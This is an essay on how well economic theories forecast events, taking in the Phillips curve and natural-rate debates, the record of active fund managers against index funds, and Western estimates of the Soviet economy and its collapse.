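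Lucas generalised the point in 1976 in what economists call the Lucas critique. A relation fitted to past data reflects how people behaved under the policy of the time, so it can fail when the policy changes and they adjust. Sargent illustrated this with American football. Teams get four attempts, or downs, to advance the ball, and usually kick it away on the fourth. If the league cut the number to three, a statistician using past games would predict that teams never kick on third down, but they would start doing so immediately. The same objection applies to the pre-war spending relation that misled forecasters in 1945.

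The Lucas critique implies that a relation may fail, but not when or by how much. Lucas also used the same reasoning to make a stronger prediction, that anticipated changes in monetary policy have no effect on output. That prediction failed. Gordon cites studies from 1982, including his own, that found anticipated changes had strong short-run effects on output. Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker announced in 1979 that he meant to bring inflation down, yet unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982. Defenders of the prediction can argue that the public did not believe him. Hall and Sargent point to four countries that ended extreme inflations without much unemployment after a thorough change of policy.

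### Was the argument new?

Forder (2008), in *The historical place of the 'Friedman-Phelps' expectations critique*, disputes both claims in the textbook story, that economists believed in a permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment and that Friedman and Phelps proved them wrong. He found the expectations argument in Dennis Robertson's work of the 1920s, a 1950 article by Walter Morton, and a 1958 report by the Committee for Economic Development, a business group. In 1960 Gottfried Haberler wrote that steady inflation would help employment only if everybody "could be fooled indefinitely". In 1963 Martin Bronfenbrenner drew a set of Phillips curves for different policies.

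Forder (2019), in *Nine views of the Phillips curve*, adds that almost nobody in the 1960s thought inflation could lower unemployment for long, and that neither Friedman nor Phelps forecast the breakdown of the curve. Forder (2016), in *A Neglected Inconsistency in Milton Friedman's AEA Presidential Address*, shows that in the crucial paragraph Friedman says that the unemployed took jobs at their former wages, and then that workers believed their wages had risen. Friedman had plenty of opponents who would have gladly pointed this out, and Forder infers that they passed over it because the argument was familiar.

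Economists who defend the textbook story reply mostly with evidence about Samuelson. Magness notes in *Historical Revision and the alleged "myth" of an exploitable Phillips Curve* that an extract from Samuelson and Solow's work appeared in 1965 under the title "Our menu of policy choices". Solow recalled in 1978 that he and Samuelson had believed the economy could move back and forth along the curve. Nelson (2018) rejects the idea that Samuelson and Solow's 1960 article already contained Friedman's version in *Seven Fallacies Concerning Milton Friedman's "The Role of Monetary Policy"*.

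Magness's evidence is weaker than he suggests, because most of the passages he quotes show Samuelson worrying about inflation and recommending job training and action against monopolies. But in 1967 Samuelson referred to a "short- or long-run curve", which suggests he believed in a lasting trade-off. The tests by Solow, Tobin and Gordon are stronger evidence, because the three economists found such a trade-off and concluded that Friedman was only partly right. Forder replies that Friedman and Phelps had caused economists to doubt a point they previously took for granted.

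Forder argues persuasively about who first made the argument. He also identifies what was new in Friedman, the claim that extra demand can lower unemployment only by deceiving people. Most Keynesians thought a government could reduce unemployment in a slump without deceiving anyone. Gordon thinks Friedman was wrong about this too, since firms lay off workers who would stay at the going wage, and anyone can read the monthly price figures. None of this much changes how the forecast should be judged, because Friedman had published the conditional claim before most of the rise in inflation, and by 1968 prominent economists were publishing estimates that contradicted it.

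### A natural rate that moves

Between 1993 and 2000 American unemployment fell from about 7% to 4%, and inflation was no higher at the end than at the start. Gordon attributes this to cheaper energy and imports, faster productivity growth and a fall in the natural rate. The last explanation is close to circular, because the main sign of a lower natural rate is that inflation fails to rise. Douglas Staiger, James Stock and Mark Watson showed in 1997 that the data give only a rough estimate of the natural rate, with a typical range for 1990 of 5.1% to 7.7%. A government with 6% unemployment could not have told from this range whether inflation was about to rise or fall.

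European unemployment was harder to reconcile with Friedman's theory. British unemployment stayed at around 11% in the mid-1980s, while inflation levelled off near 5%. Friedman's theory implied that the natural rate had also climbed to about 11%. Some economists, including Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers, suggested that long spells of unemployment raise the natural rate, for example because people out of work lose skills. If so, monetary policy can affect unemployment for many years, which Friedman had denied.

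### The missing disinflation after 2008

After the financial crisis, American unemployment averaged more than 8.5% from 2009 to 2013. If the natural rate was 5%, people expected inflation to match the previous year's, and each point of unemployment above the natural rate lowered inflation by half a point a year, inflation should have fallen by about nine points over those five years, from roughly 2% to −7%. In 2013 it was 1.5%.

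The same equation had worked in the 1980s. With a natural rate of 6%, it implies that inflation would fall by 5.5 percentage points between 1981 and 1986. Gordon puts the actual fall at about seven points, helped by cheaper oil and a strong dollar. He suggests that inflation had become less sensitive to unemployment since then and that people had come to trust the Federal Reserve's 2% target. Jonathon Hazell, Emi Nakamura and colleagues found in 2022, using price data for individual states, that inflation had responded only weakly to unemployment even in the early 1980s. They attribute most of Volcker's success to persuading people that inflation would stay low.

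Blanchard pointed out in 2016 that if people expect 2% inflation whatever happened last year, the trade-off of the 1960s returns. In 2018, Gordon asked whether falling unemployment would now bring a small, fixed rise in inflation or the acceleration that Friedman predicted. Unemployment stayed below 4% for most of the next two years, and inflation hardly moved before the pandemic. This doesn't contradict Friedman's main argument. He had said that Phillips's curve suited a world in which people firmly expect stable prices, and a central bank that used the trade-off heavily would soon weaken that expectation. But the episode does make the theory harder to test, because economists can explain a surprise by changing their estimate of either expected inflation or the natural rate. Phillips-curve forecasts have also struggled to beat the simple rule that inflation will stay where it is.

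Friedman's claim about the long run has fared better. Lucas found in 1973 that countries with high inflation did not have lower unemployment, and Hall and Sargent conclude that half a century of research has found no lasting effect of monetary policy on unemployment. But Hall and Sargent think the Phillips curve has little value in explaining inflation. Blanchard (2018) judged the evidence against the natural rate hypothesis suggestive but inconclusive, and advised policymakers to keep the hypothesis as their working assumption.

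### The cheap disinflation after 2022

In June 2022, with inflation at its peak, Summers said that containing it would take five years of 6% unemployment, two years of 7.5% or one year of 10%. In each option, the yearly excess of unemployment over 5% sums to five percentage points. With b at 0.5 in the equation, that lowers inflation by 2.5 points. Over the next two years, inflation excluding food and energy fell by 2.6 points, from 5.9% to 3.3%, and unemployment never rose above 4.1%.

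Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Blanchard concluded in 2023 that energy prices, food prices and shortages had caused most of the initial surge. Those pressures eased, and people's long-term expectations had barely moved, so there was no inflationary spiral to stop. Summers's error was therefore in his auxiliary assumption that expectations follow recent inflation, which had been reasonable in the 1970s.

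Some economists made better forecasts at the time. In July 2022 Andrew Figura and Christopher Waller, both at the Federal Reserve, argued that firms had so many unfilled vacancies that they could cut back on hiring without laying off many people. Blanchard, Summers and Alex Domash replied that vacancies had never fallen far in the United States without a large rise in unemployment. Vacancies then fell from about 12 million to about 8 million in just over two years, while the unemployment rate rose by about half a percentage point. A theoretical argument about an unusual labour market gave a better forecast than the historical pattern did.

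## Efficient markets and the returns of active fund managers

Friedman's argument relied on people acting on what they can foresee, as workers do when they expect higher prices and ask for higher wages. Financial economists assumed the same of investors and concluded that professionals who try to beat the stock market would not reliably succeed. The American economist William Sharpe later reached almost the same forecast using only arithmetic, with no assumption about how investors behave. The forecast has held up very well, but Sharpe's argument shows that it could be right even if the theory behind it is wrong.

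### Two routes to the same forecast

An active fund pays managers to choose which shares to buy and when. An index fund, the usual passive alternative, holds shares in every company in a market, in proportion to the total value of each company's shares.

Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices fully reflect the available information. Competition makes this happen. If traders learn that a $50 share will be worth $60 next month, they buy it until the price is close to $60, and the gain disappears before most people can earn it. After that, only news moves the price, and nobody can predict news. Fama distinguished three versions, in which prices reflect past prices, all public information, or private information as well. Under the second version, a manager who studies company accounts may beat the market in some years, but only by luck or by taking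 more risk.

In *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, Sharpe (1991) divides a market's shareholders into passive investors, who hold all of its shares in market proportions, and active investors, who hold anything else. Suppose the market returns 8% in a year and passive investors own 40% of it. They earn 8% before costs because their holdings mirror the market. Active investors, who own the other 60%, must also average 8% before costs, since the two groups together own the whole market. Active investors pay more for research and trading, so after costs their average dollar earns less than the average passive dollar, whether or not prices are accurate.

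Small differences in fees add up over time. Suppose two people each invest $10,000 for twenty years in a market that returns 8% a year. One pays 0.05% a year for an index fund and ends with about $46,180. The other pays 0.80% a year for an active fund that matches the market before fees, and ends with about $40,170, or 13% less. Elm Wealth (2023), an investment firm, puts the actual gap in fees between American active and index share funds at roughly 0.6% a year.

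Over a single year, luck matters much more than costs. Suppose active funds have no skill and trail index funds by an average of 0.75 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 5 points. About 44% would beat the index funds in any one year. Over twenty years, good and bad luck partly cancel out while costs add up, so only about 25% would be ahead.

### Jensen, Carhart, and Fama and French

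According to *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026), Alfred Cowles made the first study of the question in 1933 and found that even the best forecasters' records were probably due to chance. *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945–1964* (Jensen, 1968) added an adjustment for risk. If safe government bills return 3% and the market returns 8%, a fund that usually moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market should return 3 + 1.2 × 5 = 9%. If it returns 8.5%, it has beaten the market but earned half a percentage point less than expected for its risk. Economists call the difference between the actual and expected return alpha.

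Jensen found that the average alpha of 115 American funds was −1.1% a year after expenses, and −0.4% when he added back all expenses except brokerage commissions. Three funds had statistically significant positive alphas, fewer than the five or six he would have expected by chance if no fund had skill.

An investor could still do well if past results identified the few skilled managers. In *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997), Mark Carhart tested this with 1,892 American share funds from 1962 to 1993, including those that had closed. Each year he sorted the funds into ten groups by their returns in the previous year. The top group went on to beat the bottom group by 8 percentage points a year, but 4.6 points of that gap came from the kinds of shares the funds held, mainly ones that had recently risen, and 1.7 points came from differences in fees and trading costs. Most of what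 remained was due to the very worst funds continuing to do badly. Past results could therefore help an investor avoid terrible funds, but they were not a reliable way to find excellent ones.

Eugene Fama and Kenneth French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, estimated how widely fund results would vary if no manager had skill. They took the monthly returns of American share funds from 1984 to 2006, subtracted each fund's own alpha, and resampled the remaining variation 10,000 times to simulate histories in which any success was luck. After costs, the best real funds did no better than the best simulated ones, and the average dollar in active funds trailed its benchmark by about 1% a year. Before fund expenses, the average dollar roughly matched its benchmark, and there were more extremely good and extremely bad funds than luck would produce. Some managers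 therefore seem to have skill, but few have enough to cover what they charge.

### The SPIVA scorecards

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500, has issued its SPIVA scorecards since 2002. Its analysts count how many active funds trail an index of the same type of share. They count funds that close as having trailed the index, because leaving them out would make active funds' record look better. S&P earns money by licensing its indices to index funds, so it has a financial interest in the result.

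Most active American large-company funds beat the S&P 500 in only three of the 25 years covered by the SPIVA scorecard, and 79% trailed it in 2025. The latest scorecard, *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026), covers a half-year in which active managers did much better. The table gives the share of funds that trailed their index in that half-year and over longer periods, using figures from S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Around the World* and Swedroe's *Active Management's Persistent Failure*.

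| Type of fund sold in the US | First half of 2026 | Longer period to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US large companies | 67% | 89% over 5 years |
| International | 49% | 93% over 15 years |
| Global | 53% | 96% over 15 years |
| Emerging markets | 38% | 94% over 20 years |
| International small companies | 35% | 85% over 20 years |

Over twenty years, 95% of funds that buy American shares trailed their benchmarks, and fewer than half survived. Even in the best of the 18 American share categories, 87% trailed. Bond funds did little better, with 72% to 100% trailing, depending on the category.

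Short-run results depend heavily on which shares happen to be rising. Only 22% of American small-company funds trailed in the first half of 2025, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2025* (2025), but 69% did in the first half of 2026. Large companies were beating small ones in 2025, so small-company managers could get ahead by buying slightly larger firms. In 2026 small companies rose faster, and the same approach hurt their results. A good half-year is therefore weak evidence that managers have become better at choosing shares.

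*Active U.S. Funds Not Quite So Bad?* (LeCompte, 2026) summarizes a May 2026 draft in which Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley argue that S&P's method makes active funds look worse than they are. The method counts every closed fund as a loser whatever its returns, gives a tiny fund the same weight as a huge one, and compares funds with an index that has no costs instead of a real index fund. These objections are fair, and the second matters most because Sharpe's claim is about the average dollar and does not imply that most funds must lose. In 2025, 82.5% of the funds in S&P's large-company "core" category trailed the S&P 500, which gained 18%, but the average dollar in the category returned 19.7% because the biggest funds did well.

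Correcting for these points narrows the long-run gap but does not close it. Over the twenty years to 2025, the average American share fund trailed by 2.59 percentage points a year, and the average dollar in such funds trailed by 1.47. In Swedroe's review of the results, the average dollar came out ahead only in international small-company funds, by 0.27 percentage points a year. Morningstar (2026), a research firm that compares active funds with real index funds, found that only 13% of American large-company funds survived and beat the average index fund over the ten years to June 2026, compared with 25% of medium-sized-company funds and 29% of small-company funds. *European Active/Passive Barometer* (Gorbatikov and Garcia-Zarate, 2026) reports that the success rate of active share funds in Europe falls from 28.4% over one year to 11.9% over ten.

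### How much credit the theory earns

Sharpe's arithmetic implies that the average actively managed dollar will trail the market after costs, so that result is not evidence that markets are efficient. The arithmetic still allows professional managers to win consistently at the expense of amateurs, who are also active investors. Efficient market theory rules this out, at least for managers who use public information. Jensen's and Carhart's results, and the finding that funds roughly match the market before expenses, therefore support the theory. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* also supports it. Of the large-company funds in the top half of performers in 2021, 4.5% stayed there in each of the next four years, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance.

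This evidence is weaker than it looks because of the joint-hypothesis problem. Judging whether a fund or a share earned too much requires a benchmark for how much it should have earned given its risk. If it earned more, either the market is inefficient or the benchmark is wrong. Carhart, for example, used a benchmark that accounted for the gains from recently rising shares, so funds got no credit for holding them. Someone who thinks those shares were underpriced would say that a manager who bought them deliberately had shown skill.

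Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that the strictest version of the theory contradicts itself. If it costs $1 million to research a company properly, and the share price already reflects everything the research would reveal, nobody can earn the million back. Nobody then does the research, so the price cannot reflect it. Prices must therefore be wrong by enough for investors to recover the cost of research. Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets: II*, accepted a weaker version, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on it is no longer profitable. This version is more sensible but harder to test, because nobody knows exactly what information costs.

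Jonathan Berk and Richard Green offered another explanation in 2004, in which skilled managers exist but their investors do no better than the market. Suppose a manager's best ideas earn $3 million a year more than the market, however much money she manages. With $100 million she beats the market by 3%, and after a 1% fee her investors are 2% ahead. Other people notice and give her money. When the fund reaches $300 million, the extra $3 million is only 1% of it, and her fee takes all of that. She now earns $3 million a year instead of $1 million, and her investors do no better than in an index fund.

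Berk and Green's model explains why good records fade even if skill is real. Berk and Jules van Binsbergen found support for it in 2015 by measuring skill in dollars instead of percentages. They estimated that the average fund earned about $3.2 million a year more, before fees, than index funds would have earned with the same money. But the model also implies that investors should match their benchmarks after costs, and Fama and French found that they trailed by about 1% a year. Many investors evidently leave their money in bad funds for a long time.

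### Momentum and excess volatility

Momentum is the hardest finding to reconcile with the theory. Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman reported in 1993 that buying the shares that had risen most over the past six months and selling those that had fallen most earned about 12% a year between 1965 and 1989, before most trading costs. Past prices are the easiest information to get, so even the weakest of Fama's three versions of the theory should rule out this profit unless the strategy carries some hidden risk. Few fund investors have benefited, though. Carhart found that the top funds mostly held recent winners by accident, and that funds that pursued momentum on purpose did not earn more after costs.

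In 1981 Robert Shiller compared the prices of the whole stock market over about a century with the dividends that companies later paid, and concluded that prices had moved five to thirteen times more than news about dividends could justify. His calculation assumed that investors always require the same return. A share that pays $5 a year for ever is worth $100 if investors require 5% and about $83 if they require 6%, so prices can fall by a sixth when investors become more nervous, without any news about dividends. This is the joint-hypothesis problem again, because the data cannot easily show whether prices moved because investors required a different return or because they were irrational.

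Even if Shiller is right, active managers may be unable to profit. A manager may know that a share is overpriced but not when its price will fall, and she can lose all her clients while she waits. The record of active funds shows that markets are hard to beat, but not that market prices are correct.

### Pedersen's objection to the arithmetic

Lasse Heje Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, pointed out that Sharpe's proof also relies on an auxiliary assumption, that passive investors never need to trade. But companies issue and buy back shares and join or leave indices, so passive investors must keep trading to hold the market in the right proportions. An active manager might buy a new company's shares at $100 and sell them to index funds at $110 when the company joins the index. Gains like this allow active investors as a group to beat passive investors before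 costs, and in principle after them.

Sharpe had mentioned such events in footnotes and thought they did not affect his basic principles. Pedersen's logic is right, so the forecast depends on how large these gains are. Antti Petajisto estimated in 2011 that index changes cost funds tracking the S&P 500 about 0.2% to 0.3% a year, which is less than the usual difference in fees between active and index funds. He estimated a cost of roughly 0.4% to 0.8% for funds tracking an index of smaller American companies, which is large enough to affect the comparison. But other traders, such as hedge funds, collect much of this money. The average dollar in ordinary American small-company funds still trailed its index by 0.98 percentage points a year over the two decades to 2025.

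### Averages and crashes

The forecast about active managers is much easier to get right than a forecast of one revolution or one depression. It concerns an average over thousands of funds and many years, so a single fund or year can differ from it without proving it wrong. One of its main inputs, the cost of a fund, is also known in advance.

The efficient market hypothesis also doesn't predict when a crash will happen. If investors knew that prices would fall by 20% next Monday, they would sell today, and prices would fall today instead. When the S&P 500 fell by about 20% on Monday 19 October 1987, index investors lost as much as the market did. This was consistent with the theory, which forecasts only that they will match the market's return.

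People who think that markets are often wrong have not been much better at predicting when prices will fall. In December 1996, Shiller told the Federal Reserve that share prices were too high. Two days later its chairman, Alan Greenspan, asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had inflated them. Prices then rose for more than three years. They fell by almost half between 2000 and 2002, but the S&P 500 did not close below its level on the day of the speech until February 2009.

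## Western estimates of the Soviet economy and the Soviet collapse

Western economists who studied the Soviet Union had to estimate the output of an economy in which planners set prices and officials had reasons to exaggerate production. When the state broke up in 1991, critics accused these economists of mistaking a weak economy for a strong one and of failing to foresee the collapse. These charges need separate answers, because a country can grow slowly for decades without collapsing, and even an economist who had measured Soviet output perfectly could have been surprised by the breakup.

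### Measuring an economy without market prices

The American economist Abram Bergson led the first serious reconstruction of Soviet national income, and the CIA built on his work from the 1950s. Noren, a former agency economist, describes in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* how analysts searched Soviet handbooks, journals and newspapers for usable figures. They estimated output growth in industry, agriculture, transport and other sectors, then combined these estimates into a growth rate for gross national product (GNP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, weighting each sector by the cost of its labour and capital. They estimated that Soviet industry grew by 8.6% a year from 1956 to 1959 and 6.7% a year from 1960 to 1963. Official claims were about two percentage points higher.

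Comparing the Soviet total with the American one was harder, because the answer depends on which country's prices one uses. Suppose each country produces only meat and machine tools. In America a tonne of meat costs $1,000 and a machine tool costs $5,000. In the Soviet Union each costs 5,000 roubles, since meat is scarce there and machine tools are relatively cheap.

| | American output | Soviet output | Soviet as share of American |
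|---|---|---|---|
| Meat, tonnes | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Machine tools | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Total in dollars | 200,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| Total in roubles | 600,000 | 180,000 | 30% |

Dollar prices favour the Soviet Union because they put a high value on machine tools, which it makes in quantity. Rouble prices favour America because they put a high value on the goods that America makes in quantity. The CIA usually published the geometric mean of the two results, which in this example is √(0.5 × 0.3), or 39%. The real figures for 1955 were similar, with Soviet output at 53% of American output in dollars and 27% in roubles, and a mean of 38%.

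In *Rubles Versus Dollars*, Greenslade, the CIA's leading expert on the Soviet economy, points out that comparing America with Italy produced about as wide a gap, so artificial Soviet prices cannot be the main cause. He calls the dollar and rouble figures "equally incorrect". The dollar figure would be exactly right only if America could switch to the Soviet mix of goods at unchanged costs, and the rouble figure only if the Soviet Union could likewise switch to the American mix.

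Greenslade also thought the data made the Soviet Union look better off than it was. Analysts matched a Soviet suit with an American one of similar quality, but they could not account for shops that stocked the wrong sizes. They gave a pound of minced beef the same value whether the customer bought it in an air-conditioned supermarket or queued for it among flies.

### Moynihan's charge

In 1984 the CIA estimated that Soviet GNP had been 49% of American GNP in 1960, 58% in 1975 and 55% in 1983. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York who wanted to abolish the agency, said after the Cold War that experts had thought the Soviet economy was about three times as large as it turned out to be.

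Trachtenberg (2018), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, accepts that the CIA's figures were probably too high but finds the evidence for a threefold error weak, partly because a very small economy could not have supported the Soviet armed forces. A third of the CIA's figure for 1983 would be about 18% of American output. The United States then spent about 6% of its output on defence, and the CIA thought the Soviet programme cost roughly as much. Soviet defence would therefore have taken about a third of Soviet output, twice the share the CIA estimated, which supports his argument. The economic historian Angus Maddison later put Soviet output in the mid-1970s at a little under 45% of American output, which implies that the CIA's estimate was about a third too high.

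Critics also cited the CIA's *World Factbook* for 1987, which put output per person slightly higher in East Germany than in West Germany. MacEachin, in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*, explains that two teams had converted the two countries' output into dollars by different methods. Another CIA handbook of the same year put West German output per person 32% ahead. This shows that the agency did not believe the *Factbook* comparison, but the 32% gap was still far too small. After unification, output per worker in the east turned out to be less than half the western level.

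MacEachin ran the CIA's Soviet analysis from 1984 to 1989, so he was defending his own work. His best evidence comes from a panel of independent economists that the US House intelligence committee asked in 1991 to review the CIA's record. The panel found it "hard to believe" that anyone who had read the agency's annual reports could think they described a booming economy. Its main criticism was that the CIA had invited misunderstanding of the comparison with America by publishing a single average when the dollar and rouble results were more than 25 points apart.

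### Samuelson's charts

By the mid-1960s the CIA had stopped warning of a Soviet economic victory, but such forecasts still appeared in the best-known American textbook, Samuelson's *Economics*. The 1961 edition showed Soviet GNP at half the American level and growing faster. Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010) reports that Samuelson projected the Soviet Union would overtake America as early as 1984 or as late as 1997. Soviet GNP would have had to grow about 2.9 percentage points a year faster than American GNP to catch up by 1984, or about 1.9 points faster to catch up by 1997.

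According to Cafe Hayek's *Growing Fast and Getting Nowhere* (2006), the 1970 edition of Samuelson's textbook, nine years later, again showed Soviet output at half of American output and again projected that it would grow substantially faster. By 1980 the projected date of overtaking had moved to between 2002 and 2012. Apart from remarks about bad weather, Samuelson did not tell readers that the earlier projection had failed. They could have learned this from the CIA, which estimated in 1970 that Soviet output had risen only from 48% to 51% of American output between 1961 and 1969.

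*Soviet growth and American textbooks* (Levy and Peart, 2011) attributes the overestimates of Soviet growth partly to an assumption that the Soviet and American economies were both efficient. Samuelson taught students to picture an economy choosing between guns and butter along a frontier that shows the most it can produce. If the Soviet Union was on its frontier and invested more than America, it would consume less now and grow faster. The diagram doesn't show whether factories make things people want. Campbell McConnell's textbook used the same diagram and made the same mistake, while Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner, who were further to the left but described Soviet institutions in more detail, did not. *The fragility of a discipline when a model has monopoly status* (Levy and Peart, 2006) suggests that economists with only one model of a subject are tempted to excuse its failures.

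The economist Bryan Caplan thinks political sympathy mattered more. In *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?*, published on Bet On It, he recalls that Samuelson's 1989 edition still said that a command economy "can function and even thrive". Caplan concedes he has no data to settle the matter, and five textbooks are too few to separate politics from method.

Economic historian Brad DeLong has defended the textbook writers' reasoning, and Bet On It's *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism* describes his reconstruction of it. In his account, the writers knew that central planning was inefficient but saw no strong reason for the proportional gap in efficiency to widen. If the gap stayed constant, a country that invested more would catch up. The auxiliary assumption that the gap would stay constant was false.

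### The slowdown economists did foresee

Specialists on the Soviet Union used the same theory of growth but reached a gloomier conclusion, because they measured productivity instead of assuming it. Suppose that 1% more labour raises output by 0.75% and 1% more capital raises it by 0.25%. If the workforce grows by 1% a year and capital by 9%, output grows by 3%. To keep capital growing three times as fast as output, the government must invest a larger share of output every year. Once it stops raising the share, capital growth slows until it matches output growth, and both end up at 1% a year, the same rate as the workforce, unless productivity rises.

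Bergson was cautiously optimistic about the Soviet economy in 1961, but by the middle of the decade he saw slowing productivity growth as its main problem. A 1967 CIA study, cited by Trachtenberg, found that economic growth had fallen from about 6.5% a year in the late 1950s to about 4.5% in the early 1960s. Productivity growth had dropped from 2.8% to 0.6%, which accounts for the whole decline in economic growth. A 1977 CIA study found that productivity had fallen outright in the early 1970s. Gregory Grossman, an economist at Berkeley, had argued in 1962 that a complex economy needs the decentralised decisions that a command system suppresses.

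This forecast did well. In 1979 a CIA model projected growth of 2.5% a year for 1981 to 1985, and a 1982 paper lowered the projection for the decade to under 2%. The agency later estimated that growth in the early 1980s had been just under 2%. But the CIA produced both the forecasts and the estimates it checked them against, and simply extending the downward trend would also have given a close forecast. The theory's main contribution was to explain, in the 1960s, why the decline would not reverse.

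The CIA was less successful when it tried to predict when a particular crisis would happen. In 1977 it forecast that Soviet oil production would peak by the early 1980s at the latest and then fall sharply. Production was 603 million tonnes in 1980 and 624 million in 1988. The analysts were right that water was seeping into the wells, but they underestimated both the reserves and how much Moscow was willing to spend in Siberia.

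### Two models of Soviet politics

Slow growth did not imply collapse, and most of the political scientists who might have explained how one could lead to the other expected the Soviet state to last. In 1956 Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski set out what became known as the totalitarian model, in which a single party with an all-embracing ideology controls the police, the press, the weapons and the economy. In this model, the party destroys every independent group, so nobody is left to overthrow it from within. Hitler's regime, for example, had fallen to foreign armies. In 1979 Jeane Kirkpatrick, later Ronald Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, used similar reasoning to argue that traditional dictatorships sometimes become democracies but that no communist state ever had.

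The totalitarian model fitted the Soviet Union less well after Stalin died in 1953 and mass terror ended. From the mid-1960s scholars such as Gordon Skilling and Jerry Hough described ministries, generals, regional party secretaries and economists as competing interests that lobbied for money and policies. This pluralist model implied that the leadership received information about problems and could respond to them, so it was natural to expect gradual reform. As late as 1990 Hough argued that Mikhail Gorbachev, the reforming leader who had taken office in 1985, was in control of events.

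Pluralists were right that the party could produce a serious reformer, which the totalitarian model made hard to imagine. Their opponents had the better account of what reform would do. The historian Martin Malia, writing anonymously as "Z" in 1990, argued that communism could not be reformed, only dismantled, because its parts depended on each other. When Gorbachev relaxed censorship and allowed contested elections, he weakened the party that held the economy and the fifteen republics together. But the theory predicted that the system would break only if its leaders loosened it, and few of its supporters expected them to do so.

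### What the CIA expected

American intelligence had the best data on the Soviet Union and strong reasons to watch for trouble. Its main judgements, as Noren, MacEachin and Berkowitz and Richelson, in *The CIA Vindicated*, report them, changed a great deal in seven years:

| Date | Judgement |
|---|---|
| July 1984 | Low chance that the slowdown will lead by 1990 to widespread unrest, significant liberalisation or leaders with very different foreign policy aims |
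| 1985 | Domestic troubles will not challenge Kremlin control or threaten economic collapse |
| April 1989 | Gorbachev's reforms could threaten the system's stability, and a coup is possible |
| 1989, joint estimate of all the agencies | The regime will get through the next two years (the CIA dissented) |
| November 1990 | "The Soviet Union as we have known it is finished" |
| May 1991 | Power will shift to the republics within a year unless traditionalists stage a coup |

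Hardliners attempted the coup in August 1991. It failed within three days, and the Soviet Union ceased to exist on 31 December.

The CIA's warnings from 1989 onwards were good, and the White House acted on them. In September 1989 it set up a secret group under Condoleezza Rice, then its director of Soviet affairs, to plan for Gorbachev's fall. The agency was more pessimistic at the time than most of the press and most academics, and sometimes too pessimistic. *At Cold War's End* (1999), a CIA collection of declassified documents, notes that the direst predictions, of widespread famine and civil war, did not come true.

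The record before 1989 is much weaker. All three developments described as unlikely in the 1984 paper had happened by 1990. Berkowitz and Richelson defend the 1985 estimate on the grounds that its five-year forecast of stability ended just before the collapse. But the forecast was for stability "over the next five years, and for the foreseeable future", so the collapse counts against it. In December 1988 MacEachin told Congress that the agency had never really studied the Soviet Union as a political system in which pressure for transformation might be building. He added that if anyone had written such a study, he would not have published it, because people would have called for his head.

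A forecaster in 1985 who knew only that the Soviet state was 68 years old, and who used the simple rule that the longer something has lasted, the less likely it is to end soon, would have given it about an 8% chance of ending within six years. The intelligence agencies did not beat that benchmark until 1989. MacEachin argues that the collapse depended on choices and accidents, and that the Politburo might have picked Viktor Grishin, the Moscow party chief, instead of Gorbachev. Noren also points to the fall in oil prices after 1985, the Chernobyl disaster and the bad harvests of the mid-1980s. This is a reasonable defence of not naming a year, but it does not excuse confidently forecasting stability without having studied the alternative.

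### Those who expected collapse

Andrei Amalrik, a Russian dissident, published *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* in the West in 1970. He thought the regime had grown too old and fearful to reform itself, the educated middle class was too timid to replace it, and only force held the nationalities together. He expected a long war with China to begin between 1975 and 1980. As Soviet troops moved east, Germany would reunite, Eastern Europe would break away, and the Baltic, Caucasian and Ukrainian peoples would secede. He had first thought of 1980 as the date but changed it to 1984 in homage to George Orwell.

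Amalrik very accurately described how the empire would break up. But the war he expected to trigger the collapse never happened, and the regime he thought incapable of reform was reforming itself when it fell. The collapse also came seven years later than he predicted.

The French demographer Emmanuel Todd forecast the Soviet collapse using statistics that the Soviet government had not thought to hide. In *La chute finale* (1976), he pointed out that infant deaths had risen from about 23 per thousand births in 1971 to about 28 in 1974, after which Moscow stopped publishing the figure. Such a rise was almost unheard of in an industrial country at peace. Together with high suicide rates and poor living standards, it convinced him that the system was decaying, and he wrote that it would vanish or collapse in ten, twenty or thirty years.

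The Soviet collapse fell within Todd's range of 1986 to 2006, but the range was so wide that anyone who expected a collapse could easily have been right. Demographers later found that part of the rise in infant mortality he cited reflected better registration of infant deaths, especially in Central Asia, and the rate was roughly level by the early 1980s. Todd saw that Soviet society was in worse health than its steel output suggested, but poor social health does not necessarily break up a state, and Britain and France survived the loss of their empires.

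Randall Collins, an American sociologist, based his forecast on a general theory of empires, which he presented in lectures in 1980 and published in 1986. In this theory, states expand most easily when they are richer than their neighbours and sit at the edge of a region, with enemies on only one side. As they grow, they face enemies on more sides, and each new territory costs more to hold. The Soviet Union faced NATO, China and Japan at once, and by the CIA's figures the Western alliance produced about three times as much as the Soviet bloc. Collins concluded that Moscow would lose Eastern Europe and then its own outer republics. He expected this to take decades, but the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

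Collins has the best claim to a successful theory-driven forecast of the collapse, because he based it on a general theory, published it in advance and named the parts of the empire that would break away. He also identified a weakness that most scholars of international relations, including the realists, had not treated as fatal. But his theory does not explain why the Soviet Union gave up Eastern Europe almost without a fight, even though overextended empires have often fought hard to keep their territory.

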